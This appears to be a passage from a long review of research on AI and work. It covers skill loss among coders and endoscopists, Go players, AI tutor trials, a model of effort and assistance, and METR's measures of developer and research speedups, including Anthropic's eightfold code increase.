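The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, as high as people without AI, and were no slower. The other 12 averaged 33%. But people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn in the first place.

Compared with the main trial, an earlier pilot with 20 people found that AI saved much more time (1.1 standard deviations) and lowered quiz scores by more (1.7). People without AI had lost time on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main trial. They expect coding agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because users of agents spend less time working out what to ask. Participants took the quiz right after programming, so the trial didn't measure whether the gap lasted.

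### Remembering an answer and learning a skill

The Argentine experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* found no such harm. When people worked on the business problem without AI, the better-educated scored 0.548 standard deviations above the less-educated. With AI, the gap was 0.139. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. The gap on those questions was 0.300 among people who had not used AI earlier and 0.200 among people who had. AI therefore narrowed the gap by three quarters while people had it but by only a third afterwards, and the later reduction could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.40).

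Using AI did not make either group do worse on the follow-up, and less-educated people did 0.17 standard deviations better. Much of the contrast with the Trio trial is probably due to the test, which asked people to recall the case and state the root cause of the problem. People who had read the right diagnosis in the assistant's answer could repeat it, which gave them an advantage over people who had never found it. The researchers call this "carry-over" rather than learning, because nobody had to solve a new problem.

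Time spent on the task seems to have mattered here too. Among people who asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who worked quickly and those who took longer did about equally well on the task (1.97 and 1.88), but on the follow-up the faster group scored 0.07 and the slower group 0.73.

Some trials do find that AI helps students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session raised students' unaided test scores by about one standard deviation, and having AI during the session added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students who had used AI also broke the test rules more often, but the gain was still 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations after excluding rule-breakers, depending on how the researchers identified them. According to Fan, students who had asked for explanations benefited most,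 while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

Fan also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate results but lowered later unaided results by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But weaker people may ask for more help, which also makes the logic puzzle results in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) harder to interpret. In that study, people who chose to use AI later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who did not. Their results with AI were too high an estimate of what they could do alone.

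### Endoscopists before and after AI

Experienced professionals have less to learn than students, but they could lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then did some examinations with the system and some without. In examinations without AI, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Zhou (2025) reviews the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

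The patients in the two periods differed. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate. But Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

Workload may also have mattered. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI system was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Osmani also doubted that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

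van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept that doctors may practise less at whatever the tool does reliably, but say that this frees attention for other parts of the examination. In their view it becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails, for example through regular sessions with the system switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

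*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The uncertainty allows a fall of up to about five percentage points, so the results are consistent with a small loss but hard to reconcile with one as large as the Polish loss.

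Seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it, and 36.3% without it afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate afterwards was almost the same as before they used AI. The doctors showed no gain or loss of skill from using the tool, although the practice they gained during the trial may have hidden some loss.

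### AI tutors

Developers design AI tutors to leave the work to the pupil, but two school trials published in 2026 found gains of very different sizes.

The larger gain came from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Teachers of a random half of the classes used Gemini's tutoring feature in about half of their mathematics lessons over eight weeks, for about 15 hours on average. They set the goal of each lesson, wrote the starting prompts, put pupils in pairs to work with the tutor and led a discussion afterwards. On tests written and run by an outside organization, Oxford MeasurEd, the pupils with the tutor scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, and stronger pupils gained more.

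The tutor mostly did not replace practice. About 76% of its messages asked a guiding question and 2% gave a direct solution. Pupils were mainly seeking the answer in only 5% of conversations.

Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In randomly chosen year groups, pupils who were behind practised mathematics daily on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which withheld answers. Pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what the website achieves without AI. Almost all of them tried the tutor, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days and consulted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they had made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

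Oreopoulos and Low also describe a 2025 experiment at Harvard by Kestin and colleagues. Undergraduates took one physics lesson in a well-designed class and another from an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. They learned roughly twice as much from the tutor, but they were tested right after each lesson, so the experiment does not show whether the advantage lasted.

Much of the difference between the two school trials probably comes from how much pupils used the tutor. In Sierra Leone, the teacher built the lesson around it, whereas in Tennessee pupils had to click on it and think of something to ask. The comparison groups and tests also differed. Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, especially in the countryside, while the comparison pupils in Tennessee had small-group teaching and often other practice software. Oxford MeasurEd based the Sierra Leone test on the local curriculum,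 and the Tennessee schools used their ordinary benchmark test. However, the interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so its true effect could be as small as Tennessee's.

Neither school trial compared a strong tutor with a weak one. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial, but every class with the tutor got the new model at the same time.

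### Go players who learned from the machine

The strongest counterexample is the board game Go, where professionals' own moves improved after programs had become much better than them. AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other very strong programs followed by the end of 2017.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) graded more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo, a strong Go program, chose its best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player made. A move that gave a 49% chance when KataGo's gave 52% scored 97 out of 100. Scores changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

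Players also left familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, the first move outside a familiar sequence scored about 0.6 points lower than comparable familiar moves. Afterwards, it scored about 0.1 points lower.

The researchers found three signs that players had not improved only by memorizing the programs' moves. Scores also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. They rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games no longer matched any earlier sequence by move 21. And they rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice. Players may still have copied general patterns of play. The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, but it is hard to think of another cause of the improvement that would fit the timing so well.

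Go differs from office work in ways that made this possible. Between games, professionals can try a move on a program and see at once how much it lowers their chance of winning, which is far more exact feedback than most people get on a report. They normally compete without a program, so their careers depend on playing well unaided. After the match, Lee said, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." Under these conditions, players can learn more from a stronger program without losing practice as the programmer does.

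### When more assistance lowers output

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, use a mathematical model to work out when a better tool would lower output in the long run. A worker has skill s and puts in effort e, and the tool supplies assistance a. Output depends on the total, x = s + e + a, and each additional unit adds less than the one before. Each unit of effort costs the worker γ. The worker keeps adding effort until another unit would be worth less than γ, which happens at a total of x\*. The chosen effort is therefore

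e = max(0, x\* − s − a)

As long as a worker still puts in some effort, each extra unit of assistance reduces that effort by one unit. Their output does not change, but they practise less.

Skill can then change in the model. Workers move up a skill level at a rate that increases with their effort, and they slip back at a constant rate μ because skills fade. For example, if output is √x and γ is 1/6, then x\* is 9. With two skill levels, 0 and 16, unskilled workers become skilled at a rate of 0.1 + 0.1e, where e is their effort, and skilled workers lose their skill at a rate of 1. In the long run, the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers settles at 0.1 + 0.1e.

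| Assistance | Unskilled workers' effort | Share who are skilled | Output of unskilled workers | Output of skilled workers | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 50% | 3 | 4 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 41% | 3 | 4.36 | 3.56 |
| 9 | 0 | 9% | 3 | 5 | 3.18 |
| 16 | 0 | 9% | 4 | 5.66 | 4.15 |

A better tool never lowers the output of either the skilled or the unskilled group, but average output still falls when assistance rises from 3 to 9, because far fewer people become skilled. Once unskilled workers put in no effort, they can't reduce it further, so more assistance raises output again.

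A short trial in this workforce could be badly misleading. With assistance at 9, the workers average 3.18 with the tool and would average 3.09 without it for a day. The trial would correctly show that the tool helps, but the same workforce averaged 3.50 before anyone had it. Budzyń and colleagues raised the same concern about colonoscopy, where a trial exaggerates the benefit of AI if doctors in the control group have already lost skill through using AI elsewhere.

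In another version of the model, the tool sometimes fails, and workers choose their effort before they know whether it will. A tool that does more when it works can lower average output even if it fails no more often, because workers put in less effort and so produce less when it fails.

Several assumptions drive the long-run decline:

- Skill, effort and assistance are interchangeable. If people needed skill to get much out of the tool, better tools could give them a reason to build it.
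- Each unit of effort costs the same. If effort becomes more costly the more people put in, assistance raises each worker's output directly, and the decline is weaker.
- Workers look only at today's result and ignore what effort does for their future skill.
- Skill depends on effort and fades. If people gained skill at the same rate however hard they worked, or never lost it, output would not fall. Aouad and colleagues also require skill to respond to effort more strongly than output responds to assistance.

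The model gives conditions under which the decline occurs, not an estimate of how common it is. Go players break at least two of the model's assumptions, since they care about their future skill and practise more because of the program. The engineers who learned Trio fit the model better. Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to spend extra time learning a library they might never use again.

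## How time moves to the work that AI speeds up

In Aouad and colleagues' model, workers respond to a better tool by putting in less effort. People can also respond by shifting their time to the work the tool speeds up, and their measured speed can then rise much more than the value of what they produce.

### When the list of work is fixed

Consider first someone whose list of work stays the same. If AI speeds up a share β of their time by a factor g, the rest takes as long as before, and the whole list goes faster by a factor of

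1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

Suppose a programmer spends half of an eight-hour day writing code and half on documents and meetings. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the day's work takes six hours, a speedup of 1.33. If it makes coding ten times as fast, the work takes 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8. Making coding another ten times faster would save only 22 more minutes. Even if the code appeared instantly, four hours of other work would remain, so no coding tool can make this programmer more than twice as fast.

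Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. The limit on how much short tasks can speed up is another example. The law applies to companies too. At Anthropic, staff now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

### Three measures of one gain

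Few people keep the same list once AI has made part of it cheap. In a note from May 2026, METR therefore separates "old tasks", which a person would do on a typical day without AI, from "new tasks", which the same person chooses when AI is available. The new tasks can include some done entirely by hand. METR then defines three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old list takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI.
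- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new list.
- Uplift in value is the worth of a day's work with AI, divided by its worth without AI.

METR's example is a software engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. If the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, they now finish four documents and eight code changes. The original day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours by hand and takes eight with AI, an uplift of 50%.

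To measure value, METR assumes that a day's work is worth √(documents × code changes). The value then rises from 4 to about 5.7, and this 41% increase is between the other two figures. In a second example, a code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, and the three measures are much further apart.

| | Code change falls from 1 hour to ½ | Code change falls from 5 hours to 1 |
|---|---|---|
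| Old list | 4 documents, 4 code changes | 4 documents, 0.8 code changes |
| New list | 4 documents, 8 code changes | 4 documents, 4 code changes |
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

A researcher who timed the second engineer on the old list would correctly report a gain of two thirds, and one who timed the same engineer on the new list would correctly report a threefold speedup.

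The order of the three measures follows from what the engineer could have done instead. In the first example, the engineer could use AI to do the old list in six hours, and so could do a third more of everything in eight. If the engineer picks a different list, they must think it is worth at least as much as that, so the value has risen by at least 33%. Before AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new list in eight hours, but chose the old list. The old list must have been worth at least two thirds of the new one, so the value has risen by at most 50%.

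Economists make the same argument about the cost of living. When prices change, shoppers buy more of what has become relatively cheap. Pricing last year's shopping basket misses the benefit of switching, and pricing this year's basket exaggerates it. Konüs showed in 1924 that the true change lies between the two. METR's version uses hours instead of prices. If AI sped up every task equally, nobody would have a reason to switch, and the three measures would be the same.

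### When the order breaks down

*Formal Uplift* (2026), by Cunningham and Whitfill, sets out the assumptions behind this ranking: people divide their time to get the most value, doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and people know how much AI speeds up each task. The last assumption is doubtful, because developers in an earlier METR study were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

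A wrong belief about which work AI speeds up can reverse the order by itself. Suppose the engineer in the first example thinks AI mainly helps with documents, and so spends six hours on them and two on code. The engineer now finishes six documents and four code changes, which would have taken ten hours by hand. Uplift on new tasks is 25% and value rises by only 22%, both below the 33% uplift on old tasks.

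METR lists other reasons why the ranking may fail. People may use AI on a task where it doesn't yet save time because they expect to get better at using it or want to find out what it can do. They may not be trying to maximize their output. There is also no standard way to divide a working day into tasks, so two researchers could draw up different lists for the same engineer.

### How easily one kind of work replaces another

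Under METR's formula for value, the engineer should spend half the day on each kind of work, however fast coding becomes. The best split would be different in other jobs. If every code change needs its own document, the engineer has to spend more of the day on documents as coding gets faster. If clients will accept either code or documents, the engineer should stop writing documents altogether.

The elasticity of substitution, ε, expresses the difference as a number. When the time cost of a code change falls by 1% relative to that of a document, an engineer with an elasticity of 2 raises the ratio of code changes to documents by about 2%. At zero, the ratio never changes. If the elasticity is constant, the uplift in value is

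((1 − β) + β·g^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

where β is now the share of time spent on the sped-up work before AI. At ε = 0, this is Amdahl's law. At ε = 1, the formula has no direct value, but it approaches g^β, which is what METR's square root gives. In the fivefold example, uplift on old tasks is always 67%, but the other figures depend heavily on ε.

| Elasticity | Share of the day spent on code, with AI | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
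|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 91% | 124% |
| 1 | 50% | 124% | 200% |
| 2 | 83% | 200% | 333% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 400% | 400% |

The elasticity also determines how much a better tool is worth. If the next tool made code changes 50 times as fast as by hand, instead of five times, the value of the engineer's day would rise from 1.7 to 2.0 times its level without AI at ε = 0, and from 2.2 to 7.1 times at ε = 1.

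How time moves between tasks matters little when speedups are small. Tom Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, calculates that a 1.1-fold speedup on half of someone's work raises output by 4.8% to 5.0% for any elasticity from 0 to 2. When speedups are large, estimates depend heavily on when researchers measure how people spend their time. A worker might now spend 10% of the day on tasks that AI has made five times as fast. If those tasks took up 36% of the day before AI, the worker's output has risen by 40%. If they took up 10%, it has risen by about 17%, and if they took up 2%, by 9%. A survey of current time use alone can't distinguish these cases.

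### Work done only because it became cheap

Cunningham suspects that even a correct elasticity would mislead, because AI mostly makes new tasks worth the time and does less to speed up the old ones. Suppose a dealer starts selling Cadillacs at the price of Toyotas. A customer who came for a Toyota leaves with a Cadillac and seems to have saved a lot of money, but would never have paid the old price. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick.

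Suppose a project takes 20 hours by hand and half an hour with AI. Someone who never did such projects by hand but does them with AI must think each is worth at least half an hour of other work but less than 20 hours. Uplift on new tasks counts each project at the full 20 hours. By that measure, a person who does two of them a day, plus seven hours of ordinary work, does 47 hours of work in eight, almost six times as much as before. If each project is worth an hour of ordinary work, the value of the day has risen from eight hours to nine, or by about 12%.

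Cunningham gives the example of spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. If the reviews also took five minutes a day before AI, but were much less thorough, the uplift in value is about 5% under the constant-elasticity formula, even though the tool seems to double a working day. The uplift is 1% on old tasks and 99% on new ones.

One of the researchers behind *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first attempt. Earlier coding tools had reduced the effort, but not enough to make the apps worth building. The researcher had built none before, which Cunningham and Whitfill take as evidence that the apps weren't worth much.

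Work that AI makes quick isn't always trivial, though. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut the rate of one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but nobody had given an engineer four years to make them, so crediting AI with four years of work would probably overstate the gain.

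This kind of switching may explain much of the gap between the median answers in METR's survey, which were three times the speed but at most twice the value. It can also happen within a single category of work. A person may spend as much time on memos as before but write more of the kind that AI drafts well. The speedup on those memos then overstates the gain on memos in general. METR raises this objection to Tamkin and McCrory's estimate of AI's effect on the US economy.

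Researchers could measure the switching directly. Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would still do without AI, or adding a small delay to each task, such as a minute of puzzles, and recording which tasks they drop. If one extra minute makes someone drop a task, it can't have been worth much more to them than the time it took.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day into the company's codebase as they had in 2024. The amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is almost certainly larger than the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

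In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who led its work on time horizons, estimated how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with code, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. With an elasticity of 1, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

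We might expect the answer to depend on the elasticity as much as the engineer's did, but it hardly does.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speedup on coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 times |

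The engineer's table began with the coding speedup, while Kwa begins with the increase in code produced, which already reflects how people chose to spend their time. If code easily replaces other work, researchers move almost all their time into coding, and a fourfold speedup is enough to produce eight times the code. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they move time out of coding, so coding must have become much faster to reach the same total, and that frees a lot of time for everything else. The two effects nearly cancel.

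The calculation also rules out very low elasticities. At an elasticity of zero, code and other work grow in the same proportion. Other work could at most double, even if coding took no time, so researchers would never write more than twice as much code. At 0.3, they would spend less than 4% of their time on coding, which Kwa finds implausible.

The cancellation is partly luck, because it works best when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of the constant e), which is close to the actual factor of eight. If Anthropic's engineers had merged 30 times as much code, the same formulas would give from 3.5 times as much research at an elasticity of 0.5 to 8.5 times as much at an elasticity of 2.

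The share of time that researchers spent coding before AI affects the result much more than the elasticity does. Kwa set this share at one half, roughly the median of what colleagues and others found reasonable, but is quite unsure of it. At an elasticity of 1, a share of one third would give exactly twice the research, and a share of 70% would give 4.3 times. Anthropic could probably estimate the share from its own records, which would narrow the range of results more than any refinement of the model.

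Kwa also considers the possibility that AI speeds up routine code much more than critical code, where mistakes have worse consequences. If coding time used to be split evenly between the two, AI makes routine code 23 times as fast to write and critical code 2.8 times as fast. Much of the extra code is routine, and research output rises by 2.5 times. Other plausible splits give between 2.3 and 2.7.

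### What the eight may be hiding

AI may use more lines than a person to do the same job. The best evidence comes from ten open-source developers in METR's trial in early 2025, who wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate, described in the note as sketchy, is 1.83. Dividing the increase in lines of code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code. With that figure, research output in the model with two kinds of code is 1.8 to 2.1 times its old level.

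Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two, because of when the increase happened. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. If newer models are no wordier than older ones, most of that later rise is real. But Kwa's evidence that they are no wordier is anecdotal, and people with less time to read the code may also accept more of it.

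Some of the extra code may come from Cadillac tasks, which are nice to have but only worth doing because AI makes them quick. At METR, people have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. The elasticity allows for extra code being worth less, but perhaps not for a large amount of code worth a tenth as much as the rest. Still, if people choose sensibly, such code must have some value. If AI makes it less than 25 times as fast to write, and people choose it over their main work, then code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as an hour of their main work.

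In October 2025, a writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers who had AI write 90% of their code were probably less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader objected that engineers at good companies are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge. The objection is fair for bugs, but a reviewer can approve well-written code that nobody needs, such as an unnecessary dashboard.

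People may also write code because they enjoy it more than they used to. In METR's first example, suppose the engineer enjoys the new tool so much that they write only one document a day and spend the other seven hours on code. The day's work, one document and 14 code changes, would have taken 15 hours by hand, so uplift on new tasks is 88%. By METR's formula, though, the value of the day has fallen by 6%. Kwa thinks this problem probably grows as the tools get better.

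Each of these objections alone leaves Kwa's answer near or above two, but together they could bring it well below two. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, points out that if AI uses 1.5 times as many lines and about half the code has very little value, engineers are producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. By Kwa's formula, that gives 1.6 times as much research. Rush still finds a doubling plausible, but would not change his estimate that much based on one metric.

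The 2.8 could also be too low. If AI made everything besides coding just 1.3 times as fast, it would become 3.2. Kwa's best guess for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5. A figure around two seems at least as likely, because many of the corrections would lower the estimate and there is little evidence on the size of any of them.

### From researchers to research

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says its technical staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive on average, but the company put the effect on its overall pace of progress below a factor of two. Researchers also have to test ideas by training models, and AI coding tools don't supply the computing power for that. Like the engineer's documents, training is work that the tools don't speed up.

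Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to researchers' output to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If researchers produce 2.8 times as much and compute stays the same, research goes 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take 3.5 times the output. Kwa concludes that the two estimates probably differ only because they measure different things.

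That explains some of the gap, but the two sides also seem to disagree about how much compute matters. By Greenblatt's formula, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would more than double the pace of research. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take about a 40-fold gain, roughly ten times the one it observed. In a formula of the same form, that implies an exponent of about 0.19 instead of 0.55, so a fourfold gain would make research only 1.3 times as fast.

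The fourfold figure is doubtful. In a separate poll, 130 of Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate of a fourfold speedup on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. By Amdahl's law, AI can make a fixed list of work go four times as fast only if it speeds up at least three quarters of that work, so the staff must have been either getting a lot of help with work other than coding or overestimating. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR also suspects an overestimate, according to the September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. In that card, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI, though it had noticed early signs of possible acceleration.

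AI's judgment may lag behind its coding ability. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a September figure far below Claude's share of the code, although leading work is different from writing its code. Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

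Outsiders can't yet determine how large the effect is. Anthropic gave METR's researchers unusual access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it redacted most of what they found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

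## How study design hides or invents gains

Estimates of AI's effect on work depend heavily on how researchers make them. Between early 2025 and spring 2026, METR studied programmers and researchers with two randomized trials, a survey and an analysis of recorded AI sessions. The results range from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to work going 13 times as fast. AI tools improved a lot over that period, but the methods also differ in what they measure and whose work they leave out.

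### A trial in which AI slowed people down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which involved 16 open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour for 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

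Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts predicted larger cuts, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time tasks actually took, so they knew roughly which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, which is much harder to observe because a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and can't time how long it would have taken the other way.

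In a simple comparison of average times, tasks took 34% longer with AI. But by chance, the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder, so the researchers corrected for this using forecasts developers had made before the tasks were randomly assigned.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they had little to learn from the tool and a lot of background that it lacked. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

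Even this trial may have missed some tasks that suited AI. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant wrote that they did not want to risk having to do important or daunting tasks without AI. They could believe that the early tools slowed developers down, but found this much harder to believe of the models available a few months later.

### Developers who would not work without AI

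METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were switching to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits, who came from a wider range of projects, took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

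METR thinks the new recruits' result, in which AI made little difference, is a poor guide to the real effect, because the trial had lost many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do about half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One new recruit avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

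A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out the few tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight shorter tasks, the trial finds a saving of 5%. The 66% may overstate AI's value, because the developer might never have done the 20-hour tasks by hand.

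Other problems pushed the estimate in different directions.

| What happened | Likely effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers with high hopes of AI stayed out of the trial | Too small |
| Participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand | Too small |
| METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so fewer people would put up with working by hand | Too small |
| Some participants left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI | Too small, if those tasks were the slow ones |
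| People did other work while an agent was running | Too small if they counted the waiting time, too large if they forgot time spent on the agent |
| Participants attempted more of the tasks that agents are good at | Too large, as a measure of the work they did before |
| The same task ended with different code quality, tests or documentation | Could go either way |

Most of these make the saving look too small, so METR regards its estimate as a probable lower bound. It also thinks the bias is limited, because the refusals involved a minority of developers and tasks. The bias could still be large, though, because a few tasks can account for most of the hours, as they do in the example. METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

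An outside reanalysis of the data METR released found that AI saved developers 6% of their time overall. It saved 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25%. If half of the work was missing from the data and resembled the most favourable cases in it, the overall saving would be about 20%. This figure is only illustrative, because the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly for its strong contrast, and the missing tasks may differ from any that developers were willing to submit.

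### Surveys and transcripts

Surveys don't require respondents to give up AI. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold speedup but at most twice the value. Respondents recalled producing 1.3 times the value in March 2025, although METR's trial was finding a slowdown among other developers at about that time. They expected 2.5 times the value by March 2027.

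METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their answers because they knew how much the developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's benefit. They may also have lowered their answers too much, or AI may have helped less with their work. Other people's answers may depend just as much on what they have heard about AI.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied (its own staff and contacts replied far more often), and keen users may have been more likely to reply.

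Subtracting the first trial's 40-point error is not a reliable way to correct the survey. That error came from 16 people with older tools, and there is no reason to expect the same error in a larger group a year later. The subtraction would cut the survey's time saving from 67% (a threefold speed) to 27%, or about 1.4 times the speed.

Amy Deng of METR tried a method that doesn't depend on memory. Deng collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven METR staff in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand. Deng divided these estimates by the time staff had actually spent, which gave speedups of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

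Deng considers these figures a soft upper bound on the gain for three reasons. The model's time estimates were usually longer than people's on the 34 sessions used to check it. The model also estimated times for a general engineer, but staff tend to do work they specialize in and could have done faster. And transcripts contain only work that people chose to give to AI, some of which they would not have done otherwise. In a sample of eight code changes by one staff member, work that would not have been done otherwise made up about 47% of the estimated time to do the changes by hand.

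The method for counting people's time could have biased the result in either direction. Deng counted every ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who typed for ten seconds and then went for coffee was recorded as working for ten minutes, while someone who read the agent's code for half an hour without typing a message might have been recorded as working for none.

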